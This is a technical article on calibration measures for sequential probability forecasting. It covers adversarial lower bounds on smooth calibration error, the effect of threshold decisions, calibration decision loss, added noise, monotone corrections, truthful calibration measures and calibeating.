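A rough calculation suggests why fair coins give this exponent. Let S be the sum of all residuals so far. A fair toss increases S² by 1/4 on average, while shading the forecast by d in the right direction reduces it by about 2|S|d. To keep |S| near B, the forecaster has to shade by about 1/(8B) in every round. Forecasts above 50% are then systematically too high and forecasts below 50% too low. Weighting the residuals by 1/2 − p turns this bias into an error of d² per round, or T/(64B²) in total. The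 forecaster does best when this total is about equal to B, which gives a B of about $T^{1/3}/4$.

### An adversary whose odds follow the error

Between 2024 and 2026, the best achievable smooth calibration error was known only to lie between the orders $T^{1/3}$ and √T. In November 2026, Ji and Gu closed the gap with an adversary that makes shading much more expensive. It follows S and sets the chance of rain in the next round to

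$$q=\frac12+\lambda S,\qquad \lambda=\frac{1}{4r},\qquad r=\frac{\sqrt T}{3}.$$

If |S| reaches r, the adversary makes every remaining day rainy when S is positive and dry when S is negative. No later residual can then reduce |S|, so a constant weight of 1 or −1 gives an error of at least r.

With T = 900, the freeze comes at |S| = 10, and λ is 1/40. The chance of rain is 50% when S is 0, 60% when S is 4 and 40% when S is −4. It stays between 25% and 75% until the freeze, so the outcomes remain quite random.

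Suppose S is 4. It has rained more than the forecasts implied, so the forecaster wants to announce more than the true chance, say 62% instead of 60%. The expected contribution to the weighted sum with weight 1/2 − p is

$$(0.5-0.62)\times(0.6-0.62)=0.0024 .$$

Against a fair coin, the same shading would mean announcing 52% instead of 50%, and the contribution would be only 0.02² = 0.0004. With fair coins, corrections in both directions happen close to 50%, where the weights are all nearly equal. Ji and Gu's adversary moves the true chance away from 50% just when a correction is due. Forecasts that are too high then accumulate well above 50% and those that are too low well below it, so a Lipschitz weight function can give the two groups different weights.

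In general, shading by d incurs a loss of d² + λ|S|d instead of d². To stop S² from growing, the forecaster must keep |S|d at or above about half the variance of the outcome. The variance is at least 3/16 while the chance of rain is between 25% and 75%, so |S|d must be at least about 3/32, and the extra term makes the loss per round at least 3λ/32. This minimum is the same whether the forecaster keeps S close to zero or lets it drift near the freeze.

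Ji and Gu make this exact by adding two expected totals, one for the weight 1/2 − p and one for S² multiplied by λ/2. The terms that depend on the direction of the shading cancel, and the rest are positive. They conclude that the expected error m is at least 3λ/32 times the expected number of rounds before the freeze.

For T = 900, this gives 3/(32 × 40) = 0.00234 per round, or 2.11 if the freeze never happens. A forecaster can avoid part of that cost only by letting the freeze happen, which means an error of at least 10. The probability of a freeze is therefore at most m/10, and

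$$m\;\ge\;2.11\left(1-\frac{m}{10}\right),$$

so m is at least about 1.7. The same calculation for general T gives a lower bound of 9√T/155 on the expected smooth calibration error. The lower distance is at least half the smooth calibration error, so 9√T/310 is a lower bound for both the lower and the true distance.

The bound also holds if the adversary has to fix all the outcomes in advance. The adversary simulates the game against a forecaster who always announces the average of the real forecaster's random choices, then plays the resulting sequence. The few weights in Ji and Gu's proof give a score that is convex in the forecasts, so randomising around an average cannot lower the expected score. Hidden random draws are necessary for keeping exact calibration error low, but they can therefore improve smooth calibration error by at most a constant factor. A deterministic forecaster already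 achieves the best possible order, even when the adversary knows every forecast.

The constants in the upper and lower bounds are still far apart. Over 900 rounds, every forecaster has an expected smooth calibration error of at least about 1.7 against some adversary, and the defensive forecaster guarantees at most about 49. The best guarantee for the distance to calibration lies between about 0.9 and 61, where the upper figure comes from Almost-One-Step-Ahead. Over the same period, the threshold attack forces an exact calibration error of at least 450 on any deterministic forecaster.

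Ji and Gu's paper is a recent preprint. They credit GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, with developing some of the proof ideas under their guidance, and say they reorganised the proof and verified its details themselves.

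## Decisions that switch at a threshold, 2023 to 2026

A deterministic forecaster can keep the distance to calibration to order √T even if an adversary knows every forecast in advance. The main objection to this result is that people often base decisions on whether a forecast reaches a threshold. Someone who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 50% will carry one at 50.01% but not at 49.99%, a difference in forecasts that barely affects a continuous measure.

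*Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) studies this conflict. Its user earns 1 for carrying an umbrella on a rainy day or going without one on a dry day, and 0 otherwise. If the forecaster says 49.99% before every rainy day and 50.01% before every dry day, a user who follows the forecast is wrong every day. Someone who ignores it and never carries an umbrella is right half the time.

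Gopalan and colleagues set such a record beside its mirror image, in which the slightly higher forecast comes before rain. Here are the errors per round, with the share of days on which the umbrella user is right:

| Forecasts | Smooth calibration error | Exact calibration error | Umbrella user right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% every day | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 50.01% before rain, 49.99% before dry days | 0.00005 | 0.4999 | 100% |
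| 49.99% before rain, 50.01% before dry days | 0.00005 | 0.5001 | 0% |

The last two records have nearly equal smooth scores, although one is ideal for this user and the other is the worst possible. The exact scores are high for both, so they don't distinguish the two records either.

The problem also arises at thresholds other than 50%. In Foster and Hart's example with forecasts of 30.01% and 29.99%, a user with a threshold of 30% carries an umbrella on 200 days but needs it on only 10, and gets wet on 80 of the 100 days without it.

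### Does the choice matter near the threshold?

Foster and Hart replied to this objection that the choice hardly matters near the threshold, which is true if the forecast is right. If the chance of rain is 49.99%, carrying an umbrella is right with probability 0.4999 and leaving it at home with probability 0.5001, a difference of 0.0002. But in the alternating record it always rains after a forecast of 49.99%, so the difference is 1, and a low smooth calibration error doesn't rule out such a record.

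Their advice to switch gradually does protect the user. Suppose the probability of carrying the umbrella rises linearly from 0 at a forecast of 45% to 1 at 55%. At 49.99% the user carries it with probability 0.499, and at 50.01% leaves it at home with probability 0.499. The user is then right on 49.9% of days, almost as often as someone who ignores the forecast. When the forecasts are right, the user loses at most 0.0125 per day by switching gradually, as in matching pennies.

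So the reply works only for users who respond gradually rather than switching all at once. Ji and Gu make the same restriction when they recommend smooth calibration error for decision makers "with smooth responses". Some decisions are already gradual, such as a retailer ordering slightly more stock when the forecast rises slightly. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella has only two options, so they have to randomise to respond gradually.

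### Calibration decision loss

Instead of asking users to change, Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, changed the measure. Their calibration decision loss is the most that any user can lose by trusting the forecasts as they stand. Take a user with payoffs U between 0 and 1. Let a(p) be the best action if the chance of rain is p, and let r(p) be the actual share of rainy days among the days with forecast p. Then, per round,

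$$\mathrm{CDL}=\max_{U}\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl[U\bigl(a(r(p_t)),x_t\bigr)-U\bigl(a(p_t),x_t\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The first term is the payoff after recalibrating each forecast to its actual frequency, and the second is the payoff from trusting the forecast as given. The alternating record has a calibration decision loss of 1, the largest possible, because recalibration would take the umbrella user from always wrong to always right.

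A short argument shows that the loss is at most twice the exact calibration error. If the chance of rain is r instead of p, the expected payoff of each action changes by at most |p − r|. The action that looked best at p can therefore be at most 2|p − r| worse than the best action at r. Averaging over all days gives the bound. (Hartline and colleagues print a lemma without the factor of two, but the alternating record contradicts it, with a loss of 1 and an exact error of 0.5001.)

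In the other direction, the loss is at least the square of the exact error per round. A user who must name a number v and earns 1 − (x − v)² loses (p − r)² by trusting p when the frequency is r, and the average of the squares is at least the square of the average.

Hu and Wu illustrate the difference between the two measures with a forecaster who says 40% on half the days, when it rains 20% of the time, and 60% on the other half, when it rains 80% of the time. The exact error is 0.2 per round. The umbrella user loses nothing, because both forecasts are on the correct side of 50%. But a user who can also take a taxi, which pays slightly more than 0.6 in any weather, loses almost 0.2, nearly as much as the exact error. The taxi looks best at both forecasts, so this user always takes it and earns about 0.6. With the forecasts recalibrated to 20% and 80%, the user would leave the umbrella at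 home on the first kind of day, carry it on the second, and earn 0.8.

A year earlier, Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) proposed a less demanding measure in *U-calibration*, which compares trusting the forecasts with using the best single forecast every day. A forecaster can get a perfect score on this measure without being calibrated. In Hu and Wu's example, every day forecast at 25% is dry and every day forecast at 75% is rainy. No user would do better with a constant forecast of 50%, but a user with a cut-off of 90% would gain from learning that 75% means certain rain.

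A deterministic forecaster cannot guarantee a low score even on this gentler measure. Under the threshold attack, the umbrella user is wrong every day, while one of two fixed choices, always or never carrying an umbrella, is right at least half the time. The alternating forecasts differ from a constant 50% by only 0.0001, but the umbrella user's loss from trusting them is 1 instead of 0. Any measure that is zero for calibrated forecasts and never smaller than a user's loss must therefore be discontinuous.

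### Why decisions allow a faster rate

A forecaster who can hide random draws does better. Hu and Wu give an efficient algorithm whose total expected calibration decision loss is of order √T log T. This grows more slowly than the exact calibration error an adversary can force, which is at least of order $T^{0.54389}$.

For example, take a record of 10,000 days with 100 forecast values, 1%, 2%, ..., 100%, each used on 100 days. Suppose the frequency of rain differs from the forecast by 10 percentage points at every value. The exact error is 0.1 per day, or 1,000 in total. But a forecast of 20% that should have been 30% doesn't change the umbrella user's decision. Only forecasts from 41% to 59% can lead to the wrong decision, and the loss is small if the actual frequency is close to 50%. The losses add up to at most 200.

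The same holds for any other cut-off, since errors affect each user only near the values at which their best action changes, whereas exact calibration error counts errors at every value. Hu and Wu's forecaster can therefore use a finer grid, with about √T values instead of $T^{1/3}$. On that grid, it keeps the observed frequency at each value within about 1/√n of the forecast, where n is the number of days with that forecast. The logarithm appears because the days may be spread unevenly over the grid.

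No method can improve on order √T. If each day's weather is a fair coin flip, then under any method the umbrella user is often right on fewer than T/2 days, with a shortfall of order √T. With forecasts recalibrated in hindsight, the user is right on at least T/2 days.

The logarithm matters for records of realistic length. Ignoring constants, √T log T is about 13,800 for a million rounds, more than the 10,000 given by the classic $T^{2/3}$ bound for exact calibration. √T log T becomes smaller only after about 24 million rounds.

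### Noise before acting

If the forecasts are public or predictable, the users have to supply the randomness. Hartline and colleagues propose that users add random noise to each forecast and then act on the result as if it were the forecast.

With uniform noise of up to 5 percentage points either way, the umbrella user sees 49.99% as at least 50% with probability 0.0499/0.1 = 0.499. This is the gradual response from before, produced by a different route, and the user is again right on 49.9% of days. Narrower noise costs less when the forecasts are right but gives less protection:

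| Noise | Right on the alternating record | Greatest cost per day when forecasts are right |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 0 |
| ±0.02 points | 25% | 0.00005 |
| ±0.1 points | 45% | 0.00025 |
| ±1 point | 49.5% | 0.0025 |
| ±5 points | 49.9% | 0.0125 |

The general proof compares the published forecasts with perfectly calibrated ones at an average distance of ε. It goes like this for uniform noise between −σ and σ:

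1. Start with a user who trusts the calibrated forecasts, and add the noise to them. The noise moves a forecast by σ/2 on average, so by the factor-of-two argument it costs the user at most σ.
2. Replace the calibrated forecasts with the published ones, keeping the noise. On a day when the two forecasts differ by d, their noisy versions are spread over two intervals of width 2σ that are shifted by d. The user's payoff can change only on the part that doesn't overlap, which has probability at most d/(2σ). On average this costs at most ε/(2σ).

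The total loss is at most σ + ε/(2σ). This bound is smallest when σ = √(ε/2), where it equals √(2ε). For ε = 0.0001, the best noise is about ±0.7 percentage points, and the bound is 0.014 per day.

Hartline and colleagues instead use bell-shaped or Laplace noise, taken from differential privacy, a method of hiding individual records in published statistics. Here the noise hides which of two nearby forecasts the user received. They get the same order, √ε, and show that the exact calibration error of the noisy forecasts is also of that order. In the sequential game, they round the noisy forecasts to about $T^{1/3}$ values, which adds an error of order $T^{-1/3}$ per round.

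### The limits of this repair

The noisy user does about as well as a nearby calibrated forecaster would allow, but can do much worse than someone who used all the information in the record. On the alternating record, someone who spotted the pattern and did the opposite of what the forecasts suggest would be right every day, but the noise prevents the noisy user from exploiting that pattern.

No other way of processing the forecasts can reduce the loss below order √ε in general either. The earlier example of the town with four kinds of day illustrates this limit. Its forecaster says 40% or 60%, and it rains after half of the forecasts of each kind. Users who see only these forecasts can't be right more than half the time, whatever they do with them. But calibrated forecasts exist at a distance of only 0.017 per day. These are 40%, 50% or 60%, and an umbrella user who follows them is right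 on 58.3% of days. The difference in accuracy, 0.083, is about five times the distance and about 0.65 times its square root.

In the sequential game, Hartline and colleagues prove a lower bound for every method that processes the forecasts without seeing the outcomes. Some sequence of forecasts at distance ε leaves the processed forecasts with an expected calibration decision loss of at least

$$\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{8}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}.$$

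At the time, the best lower bound on the distance was of order $T^{1/3}$ in total, or $T^{-2/3}$ per round. With a loss of order $\sqrt{ε}$ at distance ε, noisy forecasts could still have matched the classic rate for exact calibration, $T^{-1/3}$ per round. The √T bound of November 2026 rules this out for arguments that rely on the distance alone, because it shows that no forecaster can guarantee a distance below order $T^{-1/2}$ per round. Substituting this for ε gives a loss of order $T^{-1/4}$ per round, or $T^{3/4}$ in total. Adding noise to the forecasts of Almost-One-Step-Ahead reaches this rate, since that algorithm achieves a distance of order $T^{-1/2}$ per round.

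This combination follows from two theorems, but neither paper presents it as a result. The constants are also far apart. Over 10,000 rounds, the lower bounds combine to about 0.002 per day, while the noise bound of √(2ε) guarantees about 0.2.

The derivation doesn't rule out better results for particular forecasters. In the lower bound, an adversary may pick any forecasts at distance ε, and these could be less useful than those a good forecasting method produces. For example, Kakade and Foster's users privately round each public forecast. The rounded forecasts have an exact calibration error of order $T^{2/3}$, so no user loses more than that order, which is better than $T^{3/4}$. This works because Kakade and Foster built the forecaster for the same grid that its users round to, and so controlled the errors at each grid value as well as the overall distance.

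Noise is sometimes unnecessary. Let b(p) be the actual frequency of rain after a forecast of p, minus p. If b is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that the error changes gradually with the forecast, smooth calibration error allows it as a weight function. The average residual weighted by b is the average of b², which is at least the square of the exact error per round. The exact error is therefore at most the square root of the smooth error. For example, a smooth error of 0.0001 per round means an exact error of at most 0.01 and a loss of at most 0.02 for any user. Hartline and colleagues credit this observation to a 2023 paper by Błasiok and others. It does not cover the threshold attack, which produces errors that change abruptly with the forecast.

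### Any correction of the noisy forecasts

Hartline and colleagues compare the noisy user only with calibrated forecasters. In 2026, Gopalan and colleagues extended the guarantee to users who correct the forecasts in any way they like, as long as the correction also applies to noisy forecasts. For every user and every correction, the gain from correcting the noisy forecasts is at most a constant times

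$$\sigma+\frac{\mathrm{smCE}}{\sigma},$$

where smCE is the smooth calibration error per round.

The second term arises because noise smooths an abrupt response. Averaging any response to the forecast over noise of width σ gives a Lipschitz function with a slope of order 1/σ. Multiplied by σ, this function is, up to a constant, one of the weights in the smooth calibration error, so the error bounds the harm.

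When comparing a user who trusts the forecasts with one who follows another rule, the noise must be added for both. In the alternating record, the rule "do the opposite" is right every day when applied to the published forecasts. With noise of ±5 points added, it is right on only 50.1% of days, barely better than the 49.9% for the user who trusts the noisy forecasts.

Gopalan and colleagues also compare with a different forecaster at distance W. If that forecaster is calibrated, the penalty for the distance is of order W, rather than W/σ as in the earlier theorem. With σ = 0.05 and W = 0.01, this lowers the penalty from 0.2 to 0.01, up to constants. They also show that adding uniform noise has the same effect as rounding each forecast to a grid with a random starting point. Random bins, which gave a reliable estimate of the distance to calibration, therefore also protect people who act on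 the forecasts.

### Guarantees that a sample can check

Someone choosing between forecasting systems can't, in general, check their calibration decision loss from past forecasts and outcomes. If no forecast value repeats, each was used on only one day, and a finite sample doesn't show whether a correction that fits those days would work on others.

Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, ask which restrictions on the corrections make the loss measurable. Requiring the correction to be Lipschitz is not enough, even though Lipschitz weights make smooth calibration error easy to estimate. A correction can zigzag around 50% with a slope of 1 and a height of only 0.0005, crossing the cut-off 1,000 times between 0 and 1. The umbrella user's action flips at every crossing. With ever finer zigzags, such corrections can fit any pattern of rainy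 and dry days in a sample. If the users' payoffs must also change gradually with the forecast, the loss becomes measurable and is related to smooth calibration error, up to a square.

Monotonicity is the restriction that works for threshold users. It means a higher forecast never gets a lower corrected value. A monotone correction crosses any cut-off at most once, so it can't fit arbitrary patterns. Estimating the loss to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors, or about 10,000 for an accuracy of 0.01.

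On the alternating record, no monotone correction can reverse the order of 49.99% and 50.01%. The best one gives both forecasts the same value, which raises the umbrella user's share of correct decisions from 0% to 50%. The restricted loss is therefore at least 0.5, so a tester using it would reject this forecaster, while a tester using smooth calibration error would accept it.

Gopalan and colleagues prove that the restricted loss is small exactly when, for every interval of forecasts, the sum of the residuals divided by the total number of rounds is small. Up to constants, neither quantity is smaller than the square of the other. Intervals have sharp edges, and Belot's high-low test uses two intervals. No deterministic forecaster can always pass that test, so none can guarantee a small monotone loss, just as none can guarantee a small unrestricted loss.

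The same paper shows how to repair a forecaster that fails. Pool Adjacent Violators, an algorithm from 1955, lists the forecast values in order with the share of rainy days at each. It merges neighbouring forecasts when the higher one has the lower share, and repeats this until the shares never fall as the forecasts rise. On the alternating record, the shares are 100% at 49.99% and 0% at 50.01%, so it merges them into one forecast of 50%. Given enough data, the same result is nearly the best monotone correction for every user, whatever their payoffs.

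### Forecasts the forecaster doesn't believe

A calibration measure may also encourage forecasters to misreport. Over 10,000 fair coin tosses, an honest forecaster who says 50% before every toss has an expected smooth calibration error of about 40. A forecaster can make this error far smaller by shading the forecasts away from 50%, the true probability. Forecasters can also reduce exact calibration error dishonestly, by choosing later forecasts to offset earlier errors.

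In *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) call a measure truthful if forecasters who know the true probabilities minimise their expected error, up to a constant factor, by announcing them. They found that existing measures were far from truthful. Their alternative is the expected smooth calibration error on a random subset of days, where each day is included independently with probability one half.

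The fair-coin example shows why this works. If all forecasts are close to 50%, the residuals are about ±0.5. Over 10,000 days, random selection alone gives the total on the selected days a standard deviation of about 25. Shading can't remove this, because the forecaster doesn't know which days will count. For an honest forecaster, random variation in the weather independently contributes another 25, and the two combine to about 35. Shading therefore lowers the expected error from about 28 to about 20 at best, instead of from 40 to almost nothing.

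This measure does not protect threshold users because it is built from smooth calibration error. In *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, Qiao and Zhao (2025) apply the same random selection to a test with sharp steps. The resulting measure bounds the loss of users who trust the forecasts, and it is truthful up to a constant factor when the days are independent. They also prove that no measure can combine such a guarantee with a low error for honest forecasts and truthfulness for every possible pattern of weather.

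*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) removes the constant factor for a forecaster who makes all the forecasts before seeing any outcome. Its score splits the forecasts into two groups at a cut-off, adds the squares of the groups' total residuals, and averages this sum over all cut-offs. If the outcomes are independent, the expected sum equals the variance of the outcomes plus the squared bias of each group. The forecaster can't change the variance, and honest forecasts have no bias, so honesty minimizes the expected score. This argument doesn't apply to the sequential game, where a forecaster can respond to earlier outcomes.

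### Calibration without expertise

Calibration alone does not distinguish a forecaster who always predicts the average chance of rain from one who knows exactly when it will rain, so it is not evidence of expertise. Gopalan and Hu point out that any reasonable measure of loss would distinguish the two.

Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, propose judging experts by the Brier score instead, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. If r(p) is again the share of rainy days at forecast p, the score splits into two parts:

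$$\frac1T\sum_t (x_t-p_t)^2=\underbrace{\frac1T\sum_t \bigl(r(p_t)-p_t\bigr)^2}_{\text{calibration}}+\underbrace{\frac1T\sum_t r(p_t)\bigl(1-r(p_t)\bigr)}_{\text{refinement}}.$$

The refinement score is low if nearly all days with the same forecast have the same weather. Hu and Wu's forecaster, who says 40% when the frequency is 20% and 60% when it is 80%, has a calibration score of 0.04 and a refinement score of 0.16, which add up to a Brier score of 0.20. If half the days are rainy, someone who says 50% every day has a perfect calibration score but a refinement score of 0.25, and therefore a worse Brier score.

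Calibeating a forecaster means removing the calibration part of its Brier score without making the refinement part worse. A simple way to do this is to forecast, each day, the share of rainy days so far among the days on which the rival gave the same forecast as today. For a value that the rival uses n times, the running share has a total squared error at most 1 + ln n above that of the final share. With two values used on 5,000 days each, this adds less than 0.002 per day. Against Hu and Wu's forecaster, the procedure would score at most 0.162, compared with the rival's 0.20, and it requires no knowledge of the weather beyond what the rival's forecasts reveal.

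The alternating forecaster has a refinement score of zero, because its two forecasts separate rainy days from dry ones perfectly. Someone who calibeats it soon says nearly 100% after each 49.99% and nearly 0% after each 50.01%, and an umbrella user who follows the new forecasts is right almost every day. But if the adversary applies the threshold rule to the calibeater's forecasts instead of the original ones, the umbrella user is wrong every day again. The calibeater's guarantee still holds, but in the long run it now rains on half the days with each original forecast, so the refinement score the calibeater has to match rises to 0.25, which is also the score for saying 50% every day.
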